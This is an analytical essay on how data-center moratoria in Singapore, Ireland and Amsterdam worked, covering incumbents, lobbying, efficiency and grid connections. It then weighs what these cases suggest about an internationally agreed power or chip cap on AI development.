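A full 20 MW data center finished in Singapore just before the pause would earn about $73 million a year at $304 per kW per month, the middle of the 2017 range. At the 2026 average of $403, it would earn about $97 million. Some of the extra $24 million covers higher costs. Economists call the rest a scarcity rent, which is income the owner gets only because nobody can build a competitor. A buyer who wanted an 8% annual return and treated the whole $24 million as lasting profit would pay about $300 million more for the building.

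In Ireland the scarce asset is a signed connection agreement. Under the regulator's ratio, a newcomer with a 100 MW site must now secure about 116 MW of new generation. If that cost €1 million per megawatt, the newcomer would spend €116 million, some of which it would recover by selling electricity. Holders of old agreements do not have this expense. Old planning approvals have similarly gained value in Amsterdam. CBRE reports that Pure DC, the developer of the Dublin microgrid, won approval for a new project there by reusing a proposal the authorities had already approved.

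These gains give companies a reason to hold power they don't need yet, either to use it later or to keep it from competitors. The clearest evidence of the second motive comes from the broker CBRE. DCNN reported CBRE's view that the largest cloud companies were renting so much colocation space in 2024 both for their own services and to keep it from competitors. This is CBRE's interpretation of its clients' motives, and it covers all five European markets together, without separate findings for Dublin or Amsterdam.

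Data centers in Ireland draw little more than a third of the power that large sites have under contract, which could reflect either hoarding or gradual expansion. A company that signed for 100 MW and plans to fill it over eight years can have the same meter readings as one holding 60 MW to block a competitor. Only site-by-site records could distinguish the two, and the public figures are mostly national totals. There is little public evidence that owners in Singapore, Dublin or Amsterdam sold unused capacity together with its power rights. Such sales may well have happened unreported, because a company can sell the subsidiary that owns a site without disclosing what the buyer paid for the connection.

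### Established operators did well

The four winners of Singapore's second competition already had 22 data centers there between them. According to company websites checked by The Business Times, Keppel has eight, ST Telemedia six, Equinix five and Digital Realty three. Digital Realty (2026) says its three have a combined capacity of about 84 MW, so its 50 MW award will increase its capacity in the country by about 60%. According to JLL, three of the four winners also opened the last retail colocation centers (which rent small amounts of space to many customers) before supply dried up in 2021.

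The selection criteria probably helped companies already established in Singapore. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*, applicants had to state how much they would invest and spend, and the agencies favored proposals with research, training and other local partnerships. Companies with local staff, customers and university contacts can make those promises more credibly. CBRE also thinks the strict criteria limit the number of eligible operators.

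However, the result alone does not prove that the agencies favored established companies, because the official announcements list only the winners. If 16 of 20 bidders already had sites in Singapore, four winners drawn at random would all be established operators 38% of the time, compared with 4% if only 10 did. The first competition was also more open. One of its winners was GDS, whose successor, DayOne, describes the resulting project as its first hyperscale center in Singapore.

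Amsterdam's 2020 budget favored existing companies more directly, since expansions already agreed with Equinix and Global Switch took up nearly all the room until 2025. Ireland's policy favored them by leaving old contracts alone. The three governments exempted existing projects because cancelling them would have been unfair and perhaps unlawful. This protected existing operators from competition, though none of the governments seems to have intended that.

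### The Dutch industry helps to write its own limits

The Dutch Data Center Association reacted to the 2019 freeze first with anger, then with cooperation. In *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019), a statement published two weeks after the decision, the association complained that the freeze was sudden and contradicted a strategy the industry had been preparing with the national government, which would have gradually steered new centers to places within about 30 km of Amsterdam. In the same statement, it announced that both municipalities had invited it to help shape the new policy.

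In the Amsterdam Economic Board's *With a straight back to the data center policy in Haarlemmermeer*, Haarlemmermeer's aldermen for the economy and for planning, Marja Ruigrok and Mariëtte Sedee, defend the policy and confirm that they developed it in close consultation with the association and others. Sedee says that serving every interested company might have required three or four more substations. Under the policy, a data center that wants more than 80 MVA has to lay its own cable to the substation. Ruigrok recalls that businesses thought the freeze "ridiculous".

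It is unclear which terms came from the association, but the outcome suited it because Haarlemmermeer's budget exceeded the association's own growth forecast and its members now knew where they could build. According to the Dutch Data Center Association, the share of surveyed members who named compliance with local rules as a key challenge fell from 30% in 2020 to 14% in 2021. The association still thought the freeze had done serious damage by signaling to investors that data centers were unwelcome. Both reactions make sense if established companies dislike uncertainty more than they dislike limits. In Ireland, Equinix similarly welcomed the December 2025 rules because they let it plan, according to *Európa egykori adatközpont-fővárosa* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság based partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

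### Ireland's lobbying moves from the grid to tax

When the Irish regulator consulted on its options in July 2021, the Electricity Association of Ireland, whose members include companies that sell power to data centers, supported the one the regulator eventually adopted, which was to set new conditions on connections (EAI 2021). The association thought that keeping the existing policy, or stopping new connections for several years, would be inappropriate or could shut new businesses out of Ireland. It also argued that the problem was foreseeable, because EirGrid had forecast the growth and the state had repeatedly bought too little generating capacity.

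EAI asked for clearer maps of where the grid was constrained, so that developers could choose sites before investing. The regulator did not require the network companies to publish this kind of information regularly until December 2025. The enterprise ministry also made a submission (DETE, 2021). Because the regulator is independent, government departments had to respond to a public consultation, as companies did, to influence its decision.

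By 2026 the industry's public case was mostly about the economy. The Irish Times' *Failure to attract data centres ‘a threat to corporation tax revenues’* (2026) covers a report by the economist Jim Power and the statistician Gerard O'Neil, published by Digital Infrastructure Ireland, the lobby group that had objected to the 2021 direction. The group's chairman, Maurice Mortell, argued that multinationals keep much of their intellectual property in Irish data centers and pay tax in Ireland on the profits from it. If they built their next centers abroad, they could move the intellectual property too, and Ireland could lose part of its corporation tax revenue, which was €33 billion in 2025.

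In October 2026 the group warned that data-center policy risked a decline in the whole technology industry and that grid connection delays deter developers. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports a lobbyist's view that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems. A new policy could let more companies sign contracts, but it could not create capacity at the substations in west Dublin, where the shortage is physical.

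One weakness in the tax argument is that a company's tax depends mainly on which subsidiary owns its intellectual property, and that subsidiary can be in a different country from the servers. The report stresses how easily companies can move intellectual property, which suggests that something other than the buildings keeps it in Ireland. The Irish Times also describes corporation tax windfalls in recent years, while the moratorium was in force. Mortell could reply that companies kept expanding under old contracts in those years, so any loss would come later. That is possible, but the group has a commercial interest in the claim and does not appear to have shown that any company moved its intellectual property for this reason.

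Evidence of lost investment is somewhat better. Authorities estimated that the limits had cost Ireland about €10 billion, according to Világgazdaság, which cites Amazon's 2025 decision to drop a planned center in Dublin as an example. The estimate depends on what companies would have built otherwise, and some would have faced the same grid queue without a moratorium.

Claims about jobs are weaker. *The Value of Data Centres to Ireland* (2026), a KPMG report commissioned by the government, attributes 876,000 jobs, or 32% of national employment, to data centers. Patrick Brodie, who studies the industry at University College Dublin, criticized the figure, explaining in The Irish Times' *The data centre dilemma* (2026) that it assumes jobs that use cloud services depend on hyperscale centers being in Ireland. His objection is sound, because an accountant in Cork can use software that runs in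 Frankfurt. The relevant number is how many jobs would leave if the servers did, which must be far smaller.

### The case for keeping the limits

Environmental groups want the moratorium reinstated and kept in place. In September 2026 Friends of the Earth called for a freeze on building data centers (The Irish Times, *Data centre expansion ‘a runaway train taking Ireland away from climate targets’*, 2026). In early November thousands of people marched in Dublin for a moratorium on large new projects, according to *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026), an opinion article that supports the marchers. Campaigners protested in other European cities at the same time, including Amsterdam.

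Irish opposition parties have focused on who gets the power and who pays. ITPro's *Irish data center expansion plans draw fire* reports their reaction to the government's plan for large energy users. Jennifer Whitmore of the Social Democrats wanted renewable power to go first to residents and small businesses. Pa Daly of Sinn Féin objected that network charges would rise for households and fall for data centers. His party plans a bill to replace the first-come, first-served connection queue with a priority list. That proposal resembles the Dutch framework, which puts schools and hospitals ahead of commercial users.

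The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Matt Kennedy of IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, told The Irish Times that he wanted growth to be planned and regionally balanced, and that the question was not whether Ireland should pursue unlimited growth. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the next large data center in Ireland is worth the grid capacity it would use. The answer depends on the economic claims that Brodie disputes.

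### Better engineering, or promises of it?

A limit on power gives companies a reason to get more computing out of each megawatt. Suppose a site may draw at most 100 MW. At a PUE of 1.5, 66.7 MW reaches its computers (100 ÷ 1.5), and cooling and other equipment uses the rest. At a PUE of 1.25, 80 MW reaches them (100 ÷ 1.25), so the site can run 20% more computing on the same type of chip without using more electricity.

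More efficient computers add to the gain. According to Mondaq, Singapore's second competition required equipment that meets a national standard intended to cut the equipment's energy use by at least 30%. A 30% cut would let each megawatt support about 1.43 times as much computing (1 ÷ 0.7). Together, the two improvements would allow 71% more computing under the same limit (1.2 × 1.43 = 1.71). Going from a PUE of 1.25 to the ideal of 1.0 would add only another 25%.

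The main change in design is liquid cooling, which uses a liquid instead of air to carry heat away from the chips. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) reports that the winning sites will use it, and that it can cut a data center's energy use by over 30% compared with air cooling. Not every site can save that much. At a PUE of 1.5, a 30% cut in total energy would require lowering the PUE to 1.05, which leaves almost no overhead. At 1.3, removing all the overhead would save only 23%. Liquid cooling could save more only if it also cut the power used inside the servers, for example by their fans. The figure is therefore plausible for replacing an old air-cooled hall, but too high for a comparison with a good modern one.

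Singapore's older data centers have barely changed. Seven years after the pause began, most data centers there still use air cooling, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore launches world’s first liquid cooling standard for data centres* (2026). Operators helped write the standard, and AirTrunk, Meta and ST Telemedia welcomed it. It gives guidance on leaks, corrosion and microbial growth in the coolant, all of which are harder to manage in a hot, humid climate. The standard should help companies adopt liquid cooling, but it is too new to have changed much.

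Operators are also planning to use more power in each rack, the cabinet that holds servers. A high-voltage direct-current power project linked to ST Telemedia would support racks of more than 1 MW each, according to eWeek's *Singapore’s AI Infrastructure Push*. A 50 MW site would then need far fewer racks and less floor space, which would ease a shortage of land but not of electricity. The Jurong Island park could eventually hold 700 MW on about 20 hectares, or 35 MW per hectare, nearly three times the density that Haarlemmermeer's policy allows at Polanenpark.

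Reusing waste heat has made the least progress. Amsterdam asked for it in 2020, but a data center can only supply heat if someone builds pipes to the homes that would use it. The Dutch association complained in 2019 that almost all the difficult projects were waiting for the government. The association had an interest in blaming the government, but heat reuse does depend on public heating networks. It also doesn't reduce the electricity a data center draws.

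So far the limits have produced mostly promises. Singapore has published no measured PUE for a site that won capacity in either competition, and the second group of winners has yet to build. When the Haarlemmermeer aldermen defended their policy, Sedee said it was too early to judge its effect. Efficiency was also improving in places without a moratorium, and Germany requires a PUE of 1.2 by law. Scarcity did give Singapore bargaining power. More than 20 companies competed for four awards, so the agencies could ask for green power and local research as well as efficient cooling, and still choose among willing bidders.

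### Why nobody held a complete stop

Singapore had the most to lose as a hub. It hosted 60% of South-East Asia's data-center capacity in 2022, according to Ashurst's *Lessons from Singapore Data Centres*, and countries in the region were competing hard for investment. It also wants to lead in AI, and AI services that must respond quickly need local computing. Releasing a small amount of capacity selectively let the government keep the kinds of work it valued most and leave much of the rest to Johor.

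Ireland feared losing the foreign investment it depends on heavily. Foreign multinationals paid nearly 90% of its corporation tax in 2024, according to Világgazdaság. The Irish Times quotes a warning that a complete halt "would send a significant signal to the international market" about the country's ability to support AI. Even if the tax argument is weak, ministers have reason to accept it, because wrongly rejecting it would lose a great deal of revenue, while they could blame the grid operator's forecasts if they reopened too far. In return for reopening to new data centers, Ireland got developers to provide their own generation and build renewables, at least on paper. The European Union adds to the pressure to reopen because it wants to at least triple its data-center capacity within five to seven years, as Wade notes.

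Haarlemmermeer's aldermen never wanted a permanent stop. Ruigrok described the policy as leaving room for growth "but with restrictions", and the municipality gained control over where data centers went and what they paid for. Amsterdam began with a similar arrangement but later banned large new sites, probably partly because the city bore the burdens while most of the benefits went to the country. The Irish and Singaporean governments collect national taxes and are also responsible for the grid, so they have more to gain from reopening. But this explains only part of Amsterdam's choice, since Haarlemmermeer faces the same local burdens and has kept its budget.

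## What do these cases show about a power cap on AI agreed between countries?

Most proposals for an international limit on AI would limit chips or the computing used to train a model, not electricity. They would use power data only to help find hidden data centers. Two proposals from 2026 would limit the data centers themselves, as Singapore, Ireland and Amsterdam did.

### The proposals and their thresholds

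The more direct of the two is Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor Albert Wenger's blog. Published before Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, it proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) of data centers they may add. The post gives no figure for the limit. Its checks come from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty: governments would declare sites of a gigawatt or more, account for chips as they now account for fissile material, and admit inspectors. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more to serve their own populations. Wenger expects AI systems that improve their own successors to need huge amounts of new capacity, so he thinks even a coarse limit would delay them considerably.

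The other is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that either delivers at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The bill would ban building or upgrading these sites until Congress had passed laws on AI safety reviews, job losses, electricity bills and several other subjects, and had expressly ended the moratorium. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

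*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office announced a companion bill on 24 June in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

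Researchers who have drafted full international agreements set limits on computing and chips instead of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.) Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing capacity than that of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored site. The draft includes power monitoring only as one way to locate chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would also restrict access to chips and computing.

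*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Five include monitoring of electricity use, and four set thresholds, none of them in megawatts. Two of the four, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, limit a computing system's speed in FLOP per second.

We can compare these limits with a rough conversion. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and 10,000 of them and their servers draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip.

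| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Power, if the chips are H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | New data centers | Total left to negotiators; sites of 1 GW or more declared | 1,000 MW for a declared site |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Speed of a computing system | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; license above 10¹⁸ | 100 MW; 1 MW |
| U.S. Senate bill | Building or upgrading AI data centers | More than 20 MW, with dense or liquid-cooled racks | 20 MW |
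| *A Narrow Path* | Speed of a computing system | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; license above 10¹⁷ | 10 MW; 0.1 MW |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 0.016 MW |

A power limit slows computing down, while a FLOP limit restricts the total computing that goes into one model. If a 20 MW site got 40% of its chips' theoretical speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half and 10²⁷ FLOP, where Aguirre and Miotti would ban training, in about four years. A 20 MW limit would therefore do little to enforce Scher and colleagues' ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but a good deal to enforce the looser one. These times are getting shorter because newer chips do more computing per watt.

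Neither the Continuations post nor the Senate bill mentions any of the three moratoria. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, a critic of the bill, uses Singapore's pause to argue against it. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she points out that data-center building in the region continued despite the pause, and she expects an American moratorium to have a similar result.

### Which lessons carry over

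Governments can refuse large data centers. In the three and a half years after the Irish network companies began applying the 2021 criteria, only one new site obtained a contract. A state that joined an agreement would have the same powers over land, planning and the grid, and the other members could detect many of the data centers it allowed. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, largely by their cooling equipment. They rely on a single analysis, in which a computer program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four that ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They think outsiders could not rule out centers of 10 to 100 MW if a state were deliberately hiding them.

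The motive for refusing is less likely to carry over, because none of the three cases involved a state restraining itself for another state's sake. The Irish regulator turned companies away to protect a grid it was responsible for. Under an international agreement, a government might have to refuse a data center that it wanted, or had commissioned itself, because a rival objected.

A freeze on new connections would also let data centers with signed contracts keep increasing their power use, as happened in Ireland, where data centers used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021. The problem could be worse under an international agreement. The Dutch councils froze development with no warning and no right of appeal, so developers had no time to rush in applications. Countries that negotiate in public for a year cannot surprise companies this way, and any company that expected a freeze would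 have good reason to sign for more power than it needed.

A rule that covers only grid connections would miss on-site power, as Ireland's rule did until the gas network stopped signing contracts. This gap may be widening because grid operators now want large customers to bring their own power plants. Song and colleagues list Ireland and Texas as places where bringing a plant already helps an applicant, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, plans a similar fast track. These plants normally connect to the grid, but a company that owns enough generation for its whole site is much closer to running without the grid.

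Capacity also moves to places the rule doesn't cover, as it did from Singapore to Johor. With AI, developers outside the rule could catch up even if no company moved. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

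The least certain lesson is that governments relax limits that cost them investment. Singapore and Ireland allowed new data centers again, but Amsterdam tightened its rules. The pressure to relax a limit on AI would be greater than these governments faced. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports that on 20 November 2026 President Trump urged American communities to make data centers pay but added, "Don't shut them off". An agreement might last longer than a domestic policy, because a government that withdrew would free its rival to build. For the same reason, one country's withdrawal could end the whole agreement, whereas Ireland's reopening had no effect on Amsterdam's ban.

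### A freeze that binds

Suppose a country whose data centers draw 1,000 MW and hold contracts for 2,000 MW joins an agreement that freezes new grid connections. The existing contracts would still let its data centers double their draw. If the draw grew by 10% a year, Ireland's recent rate, it would reach 2,000 MW in a little over seven years. At 31%, the Irish rate in 2022, it would take less than three. Some sites would never fill, but until the contracts ran out, the freeze would hold back only companies that had no contract or had used theirs up.

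To limit power use immediately, the agreement must cap the power that data centers draw, so somebody has to divide 1,000 MW among owners who were promised 2,000 MW. Suppose two sites each hold a 400 MW contract, and one draws 350 MW and the other 50 MW. The government could cap their combined draw at 400 MW either by freezing each site at its present draw or by halving both contracts. A freeze would deny the second owner 350 MW of promised growth. Halving the contracts would force the first owner to turn off 150 MW of running computers, while the second could add 150 MW. Trading would make halving less disruptive, since the first owner could buy the 150 MW that the second was not yet using.

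Either option takes away something that companies have paid for, which all three governments avoided. Even in Ireland, only the newest contracts let the grid operator lower a running site's maximum power draw. A country in the example would probably need to pass new legislation and perhaps compensate the companies.

The ceiling also has to cover power from every source. If a 1,000 MW ceiling applied only to grid power and companies installed 300 MW of gas engines, the data centers could draw 1,300 MW. Counting the engines' output requires meters on the generators and someone to check them.

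Even a complete ceiling on power would not hold AI computing at its present level. Purser puts AI at about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025. If it also took a quarter of the power, the country in the example would use 250 MW for AI and 750 MW for everything else, from banking to video. Owners could then double the power used for AI, without raising the national total, by moving a third of the other work abroad. Newer chips would also increase computing under the ceiling. If each year's chips did 30% more computing per watt and owners replaced all their chips every year, the same 1,000 MW would do twice the computing in under three years. To hold computing constant, the ceiling would have to fall to about 770 MW after one year and 590 MW after two.

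The agreement would therefore need to limit chips as well as power, or lower the power cap on a schedule that anticipated better chips. The U.S. Senate bill is meant to close part of this gap by banning upgrades to existing data centers. None of the three moratoria banned all upgrades. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so a court might have to decide whether replacing old servers counts.

The ceiling blocks up to 1,000 MW of growth that the contracts would have allowed. If 60% to 90% of the full 1,000 MW moved abroad, as roughly estimated for Singapore, 600 to 900 MW would open in countries outside the agreement. The net reduction would then be only 100 to 400 MW, unless those countries joined or could not get the chips.

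### How an agreement on AI would differ

The three governments wanted to protect local land and grids. Singapore still saved the electricity when a data center went to Johor instead, and Amsterdam can avoid building three substations whether the companies it turned away build elsewhere or give up. But for an agreement meant to slow AI, a data center that moves to another country is a failure, so a moratorium's local success may be little evidence of whether the same measure would work internationally.

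The moratoria also involved no foreign inspectors. Irish and Dutch public statistics leave out each site's power use, but under an agreement, rival states would be expected to share such figures and probably to let each other's officials inside. Some AI computing may also sit in sensitive military facilities, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns. Meter readings could not replace inspections. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computing a site could have done in secret.

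Much of the work in the three hubs had to stay close to its users or networks, whereas a company can train an AI model almost anywhere with power and a fiber connection. Qu and colleagues estimate that sending data takes about 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. At that rate, sending 100 terabytes of training data would take 6 MWh, which a 100 MW site uses in under four minutes. They also estimate that about half of the installed capacity in undersea cables is unused. This suggests that AI training would move more readily than the work Singapore turned away.

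Singapore also had a neighbor that welcomed data centers, and AI companies have several such places to go. Purser cites a projection that data-center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are trying to attract developers with energy and capital. But some likely destinations are short of grid capacity. Canada and the Nordic countries are two of the regions favored in Qu and colleagues' model, and Song and colleagues list Alberta and Denmark among the places where grid operators have paused new applications.

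An agreement that included the United States would also start from a stronger position than Singapore did. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Singapore restricted the expansion of about 1,000 MW of existing capacity in a region that was about to add thousands. A freeze on American sites would cover most of the relevant capacity from the first day, although new clusters could still open elsewhere.

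### Chips as a second control

A company that leaves Singapore for Johor can find land and power, but it still has to buy its AI chips from a handful of suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could halt production if tracking failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a similar case, adding that chips are easy to count and that advanced training needs many of them.

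Existing chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to reduce the number without a known owner to around a million, though knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily show where it is.

The United States already uses chip export rules to regulate data centers abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule on remote computing for Chinese companies, which applies to data centers anywhere in the world. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule's threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, or under 1 MW by the conversion above. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law-firm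 briefing, explains that the threshold applies to the combined computing of digitally linked sites, so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings. Existing providers have 90 days to get a license. The rule therefore covers data centers that are already running, whereas the moratoria did not affect those centers' contracts.

The rule shows what a chip control could add to a power cap, but it is one country's measure against a rival, and it is new. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing abroad, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An inspector could then compare a site's electricity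 use with the number of chips it claims to have, which would make cheating harder.

Chip controls weaken over time. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so an agreement would have to cover ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites smaller than about 10 MW to be very hard to find. Purser accepts that export controls help the United States keep its lead for now, but thinks they eventually push countries such as China to build their own supply chains.

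### Optimists and pessimists

Wenger makes the best case for optimism. He argues that gigawatt sites are visible from space and easier to find than uranium enrichment plants, and that advanced chips pass through only a few chokepoints. He also thinks a slowdown would suit the companies, because their customers are years from making full use of current models, the cost of keeping up with competitors keeps rising, and no company can stop alone without losing its place. The U.S. Senate bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that he would favor trying to slow down on similar terms.

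The moratoria give this view some support. Established operators in Ireland and the Netherlands accepted limits that let them plan and kept newcomers out. A freeze on AI data centers would similarly favor companies that already had capacity. However, the Dutch industry was most content with budgets that exceeded its own forecasts, so its support is poor evidence that AI companies would accept a limit that held them back.

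Purser makes the best case for pessimism about a cap. She argues that nuclear controls work because weapons need rare materials, while a data center mainly needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, only some of which are easy to restrict. She calls the physical infrastructure of computing "quite fungible", meaning that one place can readily replace another. In her view, a country that stopped building would lose the influence it gains from hosting data centers, and AI development would continue elsewhere. Johor's growth supports her reading of Singapore, but Singapore's pause did not restrict chips, and Malaysia was not a party to it. Her example is therefore strong evidence against a national moratorium, but weaker evidence against an agreement that covers neighboring countries and chip makers.

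The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to help the United States and China enforce an international power cap on AI, because most of the companies that make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines are based there.

Political events in late 2026 made an agreement between countries look less likely. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted America to stay ahead of China, while Xi promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI to developing countries. Amodei, who had just proposed that the industry pace itself, conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify. In November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. Such a tax could discourage companies from moving data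 centers abroad to avoid a power cap, but Trump wants it to keep construction in America.
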